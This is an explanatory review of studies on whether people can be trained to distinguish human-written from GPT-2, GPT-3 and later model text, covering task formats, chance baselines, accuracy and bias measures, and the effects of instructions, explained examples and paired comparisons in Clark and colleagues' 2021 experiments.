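# Training people to distinguish human-written from machine-generated text

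## What are raters asked to do, and how is their success measured?

Since about 2019, computer programs have been able to write English passages that many readers mistake for human writing. To measure how often this happens, researchers show people, called raters, short texts and ask whether a human or a machine wrote each one. Early raters often did little better than guessing, and between 2019 and 2022 several research teams tried to teach them. Some teams wrote short instructions or explained examples, and one built a game with points. It is hard to say whether the teaching worked, because the answer depends on how a study asks the question and what it counts as a right answer.

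### The programs that write the text

A language model is a program that takes some words and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To write, it picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The training experiments mostly used two models from the AI company OpenAI, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 came out in 2019 in four sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The text that a model starts from is its prompt. To get a news article from GPT-3, for instance, Brown and colleagues gave it some earlier articles, followed by the title and subtitle of the new one.

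Models usually pick the next word by sampling, which means drawing at random, with likely words drawn more often. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) explain that thousands of unlikely words each have a tiny probability, but together they are likely enough that the model eventually draws one and produces an odd phrase or a contradiction. Developers therefore exclude the unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates, such as the 40 most likely, while nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words up to a set share of the total probability, such as 96%. Top-k text was the hardest for raters to catch, because most of the slips they would have noticed were gone, but the easiest for detection software, because the text relies so heavily on common words.

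These settings can matter as much as the choice of model, so a finding about "GPT-3 text" describes GPT-3 at particular settings. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked people to mark errors in news paragraphs. When GPT-3 always took the most likely next word, people marked more errors in its text than in text from the largest GPT-2. With a penalty for repeating words, the number of marked errors fell to about the level of human writing.

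### Why ask people at all?

The exercise descends from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to work out which is the machine. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) stresses one large difference, which is that someone judging a finished text has only the words on the page and can't ask follow-up questions as Turing's interrogator could.

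One reason to run such a test is to grade the generator. OpenAI trained its models to imitate human text, so if people cannot tell the two apart, that is some evidence that the imitation is good. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) state the assumption that a system is better when people are worse at detecting its text, and they call it counterintuitive. The other reason is concern about deception. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount that OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for months because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

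These two purposes call for different raters. A researcher testing whether the public can be fooled wants ordinary readers with no preparation, which is why Brown and colleagues recruited from the general US population. Grading a generator requires raters who notice as much as possible, and unprepared readers may miss too much. Training therefore matters most for grading generators, and is relevant to testing the public only if someone proposes to train the readers who need protecting.

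### Three ways to put the question

In the most common format, raters see one text at a time and rate it. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), which supplies much of the evidence on training, gave each rater five passages and four possible answers: "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" and "definitely machine-generated". The scale came from Ippolito and colleagues. For most of their analysis, Clark and colleagues merged the four answers into two, human and machine, and measured confidence by the share of "definitely" answers. Brown and colleagues also offered "I don't know", which raters chose 7.8% of the time for the largest GPT-3 model, and excluded those answers when calculating accuracy.

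In the second format, raters choose between two texts, one written by a human and one generated by a machine. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) used this format with Czech texts in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the opening of a human text and showed raters about 100 words of its continuation beside about 100 words of the human's own. Raters said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written and how sure they were.

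The third is the boundary task. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), each passage has ten sentences, and the first is always written by a human. Raters reveal the rest one by one and stop at the first sentence that seems machine-generated. Stopping exactly at the switch earns five points, one sentence late earns four, and so on down to zero. A late stop can still earn points because the chosen sentence is machine-generated. Stopping early earns nothing, since it mistakes a human sentence for a machine's. About a tenth of the passages have no switch.

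The boundary task is closer to how people use these programs, since a model normally continues something that a person began. But Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that people also edit and mix what a model gives them, and that researchers have no agreed definition of machine-generated text. Experimenters avoid these problems by generating the machine passages themselves, so they know the source of every text or sentence.

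### What counts as chance

Suppose half the texts are human-written and a rater guesses "machine" for a random share *p* of them. On average, the rater is right about *p* of the machine texts and 1 − *p* of the human ones, so the expected accuracy is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, however often the rater guesses "machine". When raters see one human and one machine text as a pair, guessing which is which is also right half the time.

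Both results are averages. Someone who guesses on five texts will get four or more right nearly one time in five, so a single rater's score means little and studies pool the answers of many. The first result also requires an even split of human and machine texts. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), about 98% of the items shown to participants came from machines. Anyone who always answered "machine" would have been right that often, so the useful comparison was between the average ratings of the human and machine texts.

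In the boundary task, random guessing would find the exact sentence about 10% of the time and average 1.31 points a round. Players in the 2022 study found it 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points. Their 23.4% shows more skill than a 50% score in a rating study, which is no better than chance.

Subtracting chance does not make the formats comparable either. Raters shown a pair can compare the two texts, while raters shown a single text can compare it only with their memory of how people usually write. Under the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such judgments, an unbiased rater who gets 60% right on single texts would get about 64% right on pairs with the same skill. The evidence mostly fits this prediction. Milička and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy was higher on pairs, and the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024)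 lists another, but also one from 2021 in which raters performed at chance in both formats. The cleanest check is to give both formats to the same people, as *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) did with a group of experts.

The task format can also affect whether a study finds a difference between models. In their 2022 paper, Dugan and colleagues found no significant gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the boundary task, whereas Clark and colleagues, who used whole passages, did find one. Dugan and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the format, because players see one sentence at a time and have less context. Studies also differ in text length, genre and choice of raters, and Clark and colleagues decline to compare their figures directly with earlier ones.

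There is a ceiling as well as a floor. Schnell imagines a judge who knows exactly how probable every text is from each source. Even this judge errs wherever the same text could have come from either. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy is

½ (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. A TV of 0.2 caps everyone at 60%. Training can bring a rater closer to the cap but cannot lift it. Nobody can calculate TV for real prose, though software gives a hint. On GPT-2 passages of about 190 word-pieces, a classifier that Ippolito and colleagues trained beat the human raters at every sampling setting, by 88% to 64% for top-k. Those texts held clues that people were missing, which left training something to work with.

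### Same accuracy, opposite habits

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right. It gives no hint of which mistakes a rater makes, and for that researchers split the answers by source. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of machine texts that the rater calls machine. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the rater calls machine. Precision starts from the answer instead: of all the texts that the rater called machine, what share really were? F1 combines precision and hit rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

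F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate).

One figure is not enough to measure a rater's success, as this invented example shows. The raters judge 100 texts, 50 human-written and 50 machine-generated. Rater A tends to answer "human", while Rater B tends to answer "machine". The last column shows the results for someone who answers "machine" every time without reading.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Always "machine" |
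|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts called machine (of 50) | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Human texts called machine (of 50) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Texts called human (of 100) | 70 | 30 | 0 |

A and B are equally accurate but differ in response bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the text. The bottom row shows this most clearly, with A labelling 70 texts as human and B labelling 30, when half are human-written. B looks far better by hit rate or F1, but the rater who calls every text machine-generated without reading it ties with B on F1 and beats B on hit rate. Training that only made raters more suspicious would raise both figures without improving their ability to tell texts apart, so the hit rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm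 rate.

Real raters seldom favour one answer so heavily. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises a test by Fiedler and Döpke in which university lecturers recognised 57% of machine texts (the hit rate) and 64% of human ones. They mistook the other 36% of human texts for machine text (the false-alarm rate), so overall they leaned slightly towards answering "human".

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common machine-written texts are. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If half of all essays are machine-written, its precision is 95%. If only 1% are, then in a set of 10,000 essays it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so its precision falls to about 16%. The same arithmetic applies to human raters, so a teacher can't expect the precision measured in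 an experiment with equal numbers of human and machine texts to hold in a classroom where few students cheat.

The last measure is agreement between raters. Raw agreement is misleading because two raters who each call 70% of texts human at random will still agree on 58% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they all gave the same answers. Raters can have a high alpha and still be wrong, for example if they all believe that machines make spelling mistakes.

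### Source, quality and errors

The training experiments measure how well people can tell human-written from machine-generated text. This ability is separate from judging a text's quality or finding its mistakes, and people who do one well may do another badly.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which readers identified the source of poems with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Brown and colleagues had anticipated that accuracy could fall below 50% if a model's articles impressed people more than human articles did. A score below chance would then mean that readers notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. This complicates the use of detection to grade generators, since readers can also recognize a machine text because it is unusually polished. To keep quality and source distinct,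 Milička and colleagues asked about readability and source separately. Loth and colleagues separated truth from source, using one slider for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake, because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is still true.

Errors are a weaker guide to a text's source than one might expect. In the study by Dou and colleagues, crowd workers highlighted problems in a paragraph without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it, and labelled each problem with one of ten types, such as bad arithmetic or self-contradiction. They marked problems in human paragraphs too, and they applied two of the labels, for claims that need looking up and for technical jargon, most often to human writing.

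Noticing an error doesn't always make a reader suspicious. Solaiman and colleagues describe a survey by Kreps and McCain at Cornell University, in which people rated the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Some participants pointed out inaccuracies or missing sources but still defended their credibility ratings, saying the story was plausible. Teaching raters to spot mistakes may therefore do little to improve their accuracy unless they also learn which mistakes people rarely make.

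## How well did people do without training?

Whether training helps depends on how well people do without it. Clark and colleagues tested untrained readers first, then tested three kinds of training with the same human and GPT-3 texts. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now several generations old, so the results describe how well readers identified machine text around 2021. With later models, Loth and colleagues found that untrained readers were guessing, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which untrained people who use language models daily identified machine text with high accuracy.

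### The texts and the raters

Clark and colleagues used stories, local news and recipes, which give writers very different amounts of freedom. For each kind, they collected 50 human-written texts and generated 50 with the largest GPT-2 model and 50 with the largest GPT-3 model. The human stories came from Reddit comments and all began with "Once upon a time". The news came from 15 local American newspapers, and the recipes came from a collection of more than two million taken from the web.

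Each model received three human-written samples of the same kind, followed by an opening to continue. The opening was "Once upon a time" for a story, a headline and first sentence for news, and the title and ingredients for a recipe. The researchers replaced any generated story that largely copied one of the samples, which happened nine times with GPT-2 and twice with GPT-3. They used only texts of at least 100 words and cut each one at the end of the next sentence after that point. They showed raters the human-written opening in bold and told them to judge only what followed.

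The raters were 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 130 for each combination of model and kind of text. Each worker was paid $1.25 to judge five texts, some written by people and some by one of the two models, for a total of 3,900 judgments. Workers had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

They also had to explain their ratings. To screen out careless work, the researchers rejected anyone whose explanation copied the text, didn't match the rating, ignored the instructions or was too short or vague to interpret. This removed 445 people, or 18.6% of participants, across this experiment and the later one on training. The rule ignores accuracy, so it doesn't favour workers who guessed correctly. It may still have let through people who skimmed the text and wrote a plausible sentence.

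### Guessing, with confidence

Raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2. With GPT-3 they were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

| Machine texts | Accuracy | Hit rate | "Human" answers | "Definitely" answers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 stories | 62% | 56% | 55% | 52% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 news | 57% | 47% | 60% | 51% | 0.09 |
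| GPT-2 recipes | 55% | 40% | 65% | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 stories | 48% | 36% | 62% | 48% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 news | 51% | 37% | 66% | 52% | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 recipes | 50% | 34% | 66% | 51% | 0.00 |

The reported test statistics imply that the GPT-3 average has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so raters like these would be unlikely to average much above 52% on the same texts. The standard error accounts for chance differences between raters, but not for chance in which 50 texts the models produced.

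About two thirds of the answers in the GPT-3 groups were "human", although only half the texts were human-written. The answers had little to do with the source. Raters called 34% of the GPT-3 recipes machine-generated, but also 34% of all the recipes in that group. Answering "machine" at random a third of the time would have produced nearly the same results.

Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. The human stories were the same in both groups, so the drop must come from the machine stories or from differences between the two sets of raters. The hit rate fell by 20 points, which accounts for about 10 of the 14 points of lost accuracy because half the texts were machine-generated.

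Roughly half of all answers in every group were "definitely" human-written or "definitely" machine-generated, even in the groups where raters were guessing. A researcher could not have told from their confidence that GPT-3 had made the task too hard for them. Agreement among raters was also close to zero, so they were not making the same mistakes.

### Two earlier figures

Clark and colleagues cite three earlier accuracy figures, one for trained raters, from Ippolito and colleagues, and two for untrained raters. Brown and colleagues reported 52% accuracy on GPT-3 news articles, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 54%. About 80 people judged 25 articles of roughly 200 words, half of them human-written. Separate groups judged articles from smaller models, and accuracy rose to 76% for the smallest. Another group judged articles from a deliberately bad model and got 86% right, which makes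 inattention an unlikely explanation for the low GPT-3 score. Accuracy was again 52% on longer GPT-3 articles of about 500 words.

Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of raters correctly identified the hardest GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 61% identified the easiest, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

The other figure, from *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019), is much higher. In that study, 900 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 20 product reviews, ten from Amazon and ten from machines. Individual judgments were right 66.6% of the time, and taking the majority answer of the five people who judged each review raised accuracy to 72.6%. These raters also leaned towards "human", recognising 79% of the human reviews but only 54% of the machine ones. About 62% of their answers were therefore "human", close to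 the share in the GPT-3 groups.

The 66.6% that Gârbacea and colleagues reported is an average over good and bad generators on an easier task, so the drop from 66.6% to 52% to 49.9% should not be read as a trend. They used twelve programs published before 2018, far smaller than GPT-3, and included weak ones to see whether judges could rank them. Raters complained of grammatical errors, odd wording and repeated phrases.

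The two GPT-3 studies also differ from each other. Brown and colleagues recruited from a list of Mechanical Turk workers with good records, paid them $12 for about an hour and allowed "I don't know" answers. Their texts were twice as long as those Clark and colleagues used. They also gave GPT-3 the headlines of the same articles that served as the human texts, whereas Clark and colleagues prompted the models with news articles other than the ones raters saw. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* calls studies of this kind "incomparable in almost every aspect", which is only a slight exaggeration.

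The two studies used different texts, raters and answer options, but untrained Americans got close to 50% on GPT-3 in both. However, raters in the 2021 study got 57% on news by the largest GPT-2, while Brown and colleagues found 62% for a version of GPT-3 of about the same size. The models are not identical, so the gap proves little, but shorter texts or less careful workers may have lowered the 2021 scores.

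Other work suggests that results depend on the workers and the format. Karpinska et al. (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that Mechanical Turk workers judged machine text better when they saw it beside a human-written reference, which let them calibrate their ratings. Raters in the baseline experiment saw one text at a time. Dou and colleagues built their error-marking study on the baseline result and found measurable differences between GPT-3 and human writing across more than 41,000 marked passages. The baseline score of 50% therefore means that these raters could not tell the texts apart under these conditions, not that better-prepared raters couldn't.

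### What raters thought machines could not do

The raters' explanations suggest that many went wrong because they had firm views about the limits of machines, most of which were out of date. One judged a text by its mention of love, "which robots know nothing about". Others thought that a machine would never use casual phrases, show whimsy or tell a cook to wait "about" 30 minutes. Several saw quotations in a news article as proof of a human author, one of them reasoning that AI cannot interview people.

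A language model can produce all of this. It continues a text with likely words, and people's stories often mention love, just as news articles often quote somebody. A model can make up a quotation without interviewing anyone. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and a rater thought a machine wouldn't understand that longing for home.

Punctuation particularly confused raters. One took a missing comma as a sign of a human writer, commenting, "A computer would know better." Another drew the same conclusion from correct grammar and punctuation, writing, "No bot could write this." Others expected machines to write badly and took errors as a sign of machine-generated text. Clark and colleagues found that raters cited formality, clarity and spelling or grammar errors as evidence for both human and machine authorship, which helps to explain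 why agreement was so low. In the comments they sampled, reasons about form were nearly twice as common as reasons about content.

The wording of the questions probably shaped what people wrote. Only raters who answered "definitely human-written" had to explain their rating. Everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human. These questions were bound to draw many statements about what only humans can do, so the comments are better evidence that these beliefs existed than of how common they were. People may also misreport their reasons or make them up afterwards.

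In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by people or by models of the GPT-3 era. The texts were of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50 to 52%, and it stayed in that range when the researchers paid for correct answers or gave immediate feedback. A separate group of crowd workers marked texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, which let the researchers compare the features associated with a verdict of "AI" with those associated with text that AI had written.

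The features that participants associated with AI-generated text often differed from those that predicted it. Texts with grammatical problems had 5% higher odds of being judged AI-generated, but 15% lower odds of being so. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of human writing, although neither significantly predicted the source. They correctly associated nonsense and repetition with AI but gave them too little weight. For example, repetition raised the odds of an "AI" verdict by only 8%, but the odds of AI authorship by 47%.

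Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such beliefs drive judgments by selecting AI-generated profiles with the features that participants associated with humans. New participants called 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Participants' false beliefs were consistent enough to exploit, even though they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

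In the same study, a simple rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants asked directly about the source. The rule called a profile AI-generated if at least a third of the people marking it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The difference gives a rough measure of how much people could gain from better habits. They evidently noticed some useful clues but lost most of the benefit by also relying on bad ones.

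Clark and colleagues had noticed something similar in a small pilot, in which 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students in language processing judged stories. The most accurate raters paid attention to repetition and seldom mentioned style. The crowd workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more than the students, who were more likely to mention repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. With only 33 people, these results were only suggestive, but the researchers used them when deciding what to tell raters to look for in training.

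## What did instructions, explained examples and side-by-side pairs achieve?

After testing untrained readers, Clark and colleagues ran a second experiment that added a short training before the same task. They recruited 1,170 new Mechanical Turk workers and gave each one written instructions, three practice texts with explanations, or three practice pairs. Each worker saw only stories, only news or only recipes, so there were nine combinations of training and text type, with 130 workers in each. After the training, every worker judged five texts, for a total of 5,850 judgments.

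The human and GPT-3 texts were the same as in the first experiment, so any change in accuracy has to come from the raters. The researchers compared the trained groups with the 390 untrained people who had judged GPT-3 texts in that experiment. They did not recruit a new untrained group at the same time, so the groups may have differed a little for reasons other than training, especially as the tasks with practice texts paid more.

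Clark and colleagues counted every worker who went through the training as trained, including any who got every practice text wrong or clicked through the explanations without reading them. The results therefore estimate what a researcher would gain by adding such training to a crowdsourced task. A person who pays attention to the training may improve more than these results suggest.

### What the raters saw

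Every rater began with the same basic instructions as in the first experiment. The training came next.

Raters in the instructions group read one more screen of advice. It recommended watching for repeated words or information, which are often found in machine text, and for inaccuracies and contradictions, which machine text can contain. It also warned against relying on grammar and spelling mistakes, because human writers make them too, or on style, because AI systems can imitate it well enough for their text to look human. The researchers based these four points on earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues and on comments from their own pilot.

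Raters got the same advice for stories, news and recipes, though it suits some of them better than others. A fairy tale can contradict itself but contains few facts to check, and hardly anyone could tell without a search whether a small-town newspaper had got a name wrong. The screen showed no sample of machine text, so raters also had to work out how much repetition is suspicious. They didn't have to read the advice carefully, and Clark and colleagues call this the easiest of their trainings to ignore.

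Raters in the examples group did three practice rounds of the real task. In each round, they read a text, chose one of the usual four answers, and then saw the correct answer with a short explanation of the clues. The researchers collected the practice texts in the same way as the test texts and used a separate set for each kind of text, so people who were going to judge recipes practised on recipes.

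The paper's appendix includes one practice round for stories. GPT-3 continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a man alone in silence "in a place that was not a place at all". He doesn't know who he is or what he is doing there. He sits for a long time, thinking without knowing what to think, then tries to speak and move but can't. The screen labels "definitely machine-generated" as the "correct answer", with the explanation that the story is repetitive and doesn't seem to go anywhere.

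This example is useful because raters can easily misread the repetition as a literary effect. A rater who believes that machines can't understand loneliness could easily take the story for human work. The explanation gives the rater a reason to see the repetition as a fault.

Raters in the comparison group saw the same practice texts, each paired with a text from the other source that had the same opening. They had to pick the machine-written one. One pair set the story about the man in the silence beside a human retelling of Little Red Riding Hood, in which the narrator admits to not knowing what a riding hood is and calls the girl's mother an idiot for letting her walk through the woods alone. After choosing, raters saw the correct answer and the explanation from the examples training, reworded slightly to make clear which story it described. They had read twice as much practice text as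 the examples group, but the explanation still covered only one text in each pair.

Clark and colleagues also tried a fourth training, in which raters had to rewrite a machine's text to make it more human, but they had to abandon it. In the main task, most raters only had to describe what they would change. Fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with the rewriting task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work. If the second figure applies to those who stayed, fewer than 15% of the workers produced anything usable. Such a small and persistent group would have been a poor match for the other groups. Clark and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk was a bad place for this kind of task, at least in the format and at the pay they tried. Whether rewriting teaches people to recognise machine text is still unknown.

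### How much accuracy rose

All three trained groups did better on average than the untrained one, and the examples group did best.

| Training | Practice texts | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 0 | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Examples | 3 | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Comparison | 6 | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Raters who had seen examples or pairs also answered "machine" more often, but that alone would not make someone who is guessing more accurate.

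Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and one of them may show a large difference by chance. Clark and colleagues therefore used Tukey's honestly significant difference test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. The adjusted p-value for training with examples versus no training was below 0.003. If the groups did not really differ, a gap that large between any two of them would occur fewer than three times in 1,000 experiments. The other two types of training did not differ significantly from no training.

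The researchers report a gain of d = 0.25. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A score on only five texts depends heavily on luck, and people who guess have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A quarter of that is a little over five points. The gains in the three domains give a similar figure. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points for stories, 1.9 for news and 6.2 for recipes, an average of 5.6. The average rater went from 2.5 correct answers out of five to just under 2.8.

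How precise is this figure? Each condition had 390 raters and so 1,950 judgments. If all of these were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 1,950 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,950) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. That gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4 to 8.7 points. Training with examples very probably helped these raters, but the data fit a gain too small to notice almost as well as one that would matter in practice.

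The calculation is approximate because each rater gave five answers and some raters are better than others. Answers from the same rater therefore tend to be right or wrong together, so the 1,950 answers provide less information than if each came from a different person. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between a rater's answers, the interval would widen to 1.9 to 9.3 points. The true correction is probably smaller, since a gain of 5.6 points with d = 0.25 implies that scores varied about as much as random guesses would.

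The choice of examples adds a larger uncertainty that the formula doesn't include. The researchers tested one set of three examples for each kind of text, and a different set might have taught raters more or less.

### Significant overall, but not in any one domain

Clark and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy "did not significantly improve across the three domains". This seems to contradict the significant result for examples because "across" is ambiguous. Accuracy improved significantly when averaged over the three domains, but not in any one domain taken separately. The abstract makes sense only if "across" means in each domain separately. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more clearly that no training helped "consistently" across domains.

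The two results are consistent because each domain contains only a third of the data. With 650 judgments per group, the margin of error on a gain is about 5.4 points either way, nearly as large as the average gain. The researchers also set a strict threshold of p < 0.00333 for the separate tests, dividing the usual 0.05 by 15 to allow for the number of tests. The 8.6-point gain on stories comes close to that threshold by the rough method above, but fell short in the researchers' own test.

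The lack of a significant gain in any one domain is only weak evidence that the training was unreliable. Even if the examples really added 5.6 points in every domain, each test would have had less than a one-in-five chance of reaching significance, and more often than not, none of the three would have reached it. Clark and colleagues would have needed several times as many raters to detect a gain of this size in stories alone.

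Stories account for about half of the overall gain, recipes for more than a third and news for the rest. Clark and colleagues suggest that examples may have helped raters drop the belief that machines cannot write anything creative. That would fit the comments of untrained raters, who often saw whimsy or emotion as proof of a human author. But accuracy also rose by 6.2 points on recipes, which leave the least room for creativity. The gain was 6.7 points larger for stories than for news, but the standard error of that difference is about four points, so chance could easily have produced it.

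The ranking of the trainings is also uncertain. Examples significantly beat no training and instructions did not, but this doesn't show that examples beat instructions. The gap between them is about three points, or roughly two standard errors before correcting for multiple comparisons. Even the highest score on news, 56% after instructions, is less than two standard errors above the untrained group. The figures are consistent with all three trainings working about equally well, each adding three or four points.

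Two other accounts of the experiment make its results sound more negative than they are. In the abstract of her dissertation, *Text Generation and Evaluation for Human-Machine Collaborative Writing*, Clark (2021) wrote that "none is able to significantly improve evaluators' performance", although the chapter on the experiment reports a significant improvement from examples. In *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) cited the rise from 50% to 55% and then concluded that every method of training people except one had failed to bring a significant improvement.

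Their exception is GLTR, a program that colours each word of a text by how probable a language model rates it. In an earlier study, it raised readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. However, readers see the colours while they judge, so GLTR is more of an aid than a form of training. Uchendu and colleagues still chose example-based training for their own crowd workers, who had to find the one paragraph in a three-paragraph news article that GPT-2 had written. They varied whether people worked alone or together and whether they were experts in English, but not whether they had training, so the study cannot show how much the examples helped.

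### Why did pairs do no better than single examples?

The comparison group saw everything the examples group saw, plus three more texts, but scored 53%, compared with 55% for the examples group. The difference is only a little over one standard error, so it doesn't show that pairs teach less. But there is also no sign that the extra texts helped.

Research on category learning gives good reason to expect side-by-side pairs to help. In *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024) review experiments in which people learned categories faster when they saw members of different categories together. Learners can find the differences more easily because they don't have to hold one item in memory while looking at the other. The benefit is greatest when the categories are very similar and the distinguishing features are hard to spot, and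 both seem to be true of human and GPT-3 texts.

Several things could explain the missing advantage, and all of them are conjecture, since Clark and colleagues did not test any of them.

One explanation is that the comparison group's practice didn't match the test. Someone choosing between two stories knows that exactly one comes from a machine and only has to pick the more machine-like one. The test showed one text at a time, so raters had to decide whether it was machine-like enough to call machine-generated. The examples group practised that decision three times, but the comparison group never did. Someone in the comparison group could get all three pairs right and still not know how machine-like a text had to be.

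Results from other studies fit this account but don't prove it. In the Czech study that *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports, people both practised and took the test on pairs, and those who learned the right answer after each pair became more accurate without any explanations. The match between practice and test is only one possible reason for their better result, because they also saw far more pairs than the three in the comparison training, and the texts came from a newer model. In the study by Karpinska et al., a human-written reference helped workers, who could see it while judging, whereas raters in the comparison group no longer had theirs during the test.

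A pair may also make the answer easier to find without teaching the rater much. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) had 187 participants judge single texts and, in another part of the study, pick the human-written one from a pair of social media comments. Without training, people were right 57% of the time on single texts and 78% on pairs. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the material, because under the standard model of such judgments, people who score 57% on single texts should score only about 60% on equally difficult pairs. Chein and colleagues think the comments may have contained more obvious stylistic clues. Still, if choosing between two texts is easier, raters can answer practice questions correctly with less thought and may learn less from them.

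The explanations could also be part of the problem. They covered only the text from the examples training, so raters had to interpret the other text in the pair themselves. A rater looking at the two stories would notice that one is solemn and abstract while the other is rude and funny. These differences are of little use for judging the next story, because humans do not always joke and GPT-3 can. The useful difference is that only one of the stories progresses. When the texts in a pair differ in so many ways, comparing them may make it harder to notice the clue that the explanation is meant to teach.

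Finally, three pairs are very few. In the main experiments by Jacoby and colleagues, students learned to name 22 unfamiliar men from photographs. Most trials showed one photograph, but if a student had mixed up the same two men twice, the program showed the two side by side and asked which was which. Students who had these comparisons reached the required standard in fewer trials than students without them, but they still needed about 346 trials on average. In a second experiment, comparisons worked better when a student's own mistakes triggered them than when they appeared regardless of mistakes.

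The comparison training had none of these features. Everyone saw the same three pairs, whatever they tended to get wrong, and nobody returned to single texts before the test. Faces are also a more favourable case, because a person is recognisable in every photograph, whereas GPT-3 does not repeat itself in every story. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by training people on either single texts or pairs and then testing half of each group in each format. If the mismatch between training and test formats is the cause, people who practised on pairs should do well on pairs and worse on single texts.

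### Practice, answers or explanations?

In the examples training, raters got used to the task, saw what GPT-3 could do, learned whether they had been right and read an explanation. The untrained group did none of this, so any of these elements could have produced the gain. Jakesch and colleagues found no improvement when they told people the right answers about short profiles without explaining them. This might mean that explanations matter, but the two studies used different texts and participants.

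Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, used a stricter comparison. They adapted the examples training to medical advice and tested it on 252 people in the United Kingdom. The human advice came from verified medical professionals on a Reddit forum, and the machine advice from GPT-3.5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. Everyone judged three practice replies, one written by a human and two by GPT-3.5. Only the trained half were told whether they had been right and shown the replies again, with the telltale passages in bold and a note on each. One note was on a sentence that hedged twice, with "possible" and "may", and another was on details copied almost word for word from the patient's question. Because both halves had the same practice, any difference between them would have to come from the answers and notes.

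Shulman and colleagues found no effect of training on accuracy in the test that followed, in which each person judged three more replies. This study is the closest thing to a repeat of the examples training, but it was too small to rule out the five-point gain. The researchers also compared people who judged advice on back pain with people who judged advice on diabetes, in groups about the same size as the trained and untrained halves, and the margin of error on that comparison was about seven percentage points either way. A study of this size would miss a 5.6-point gain from training about two times in three.

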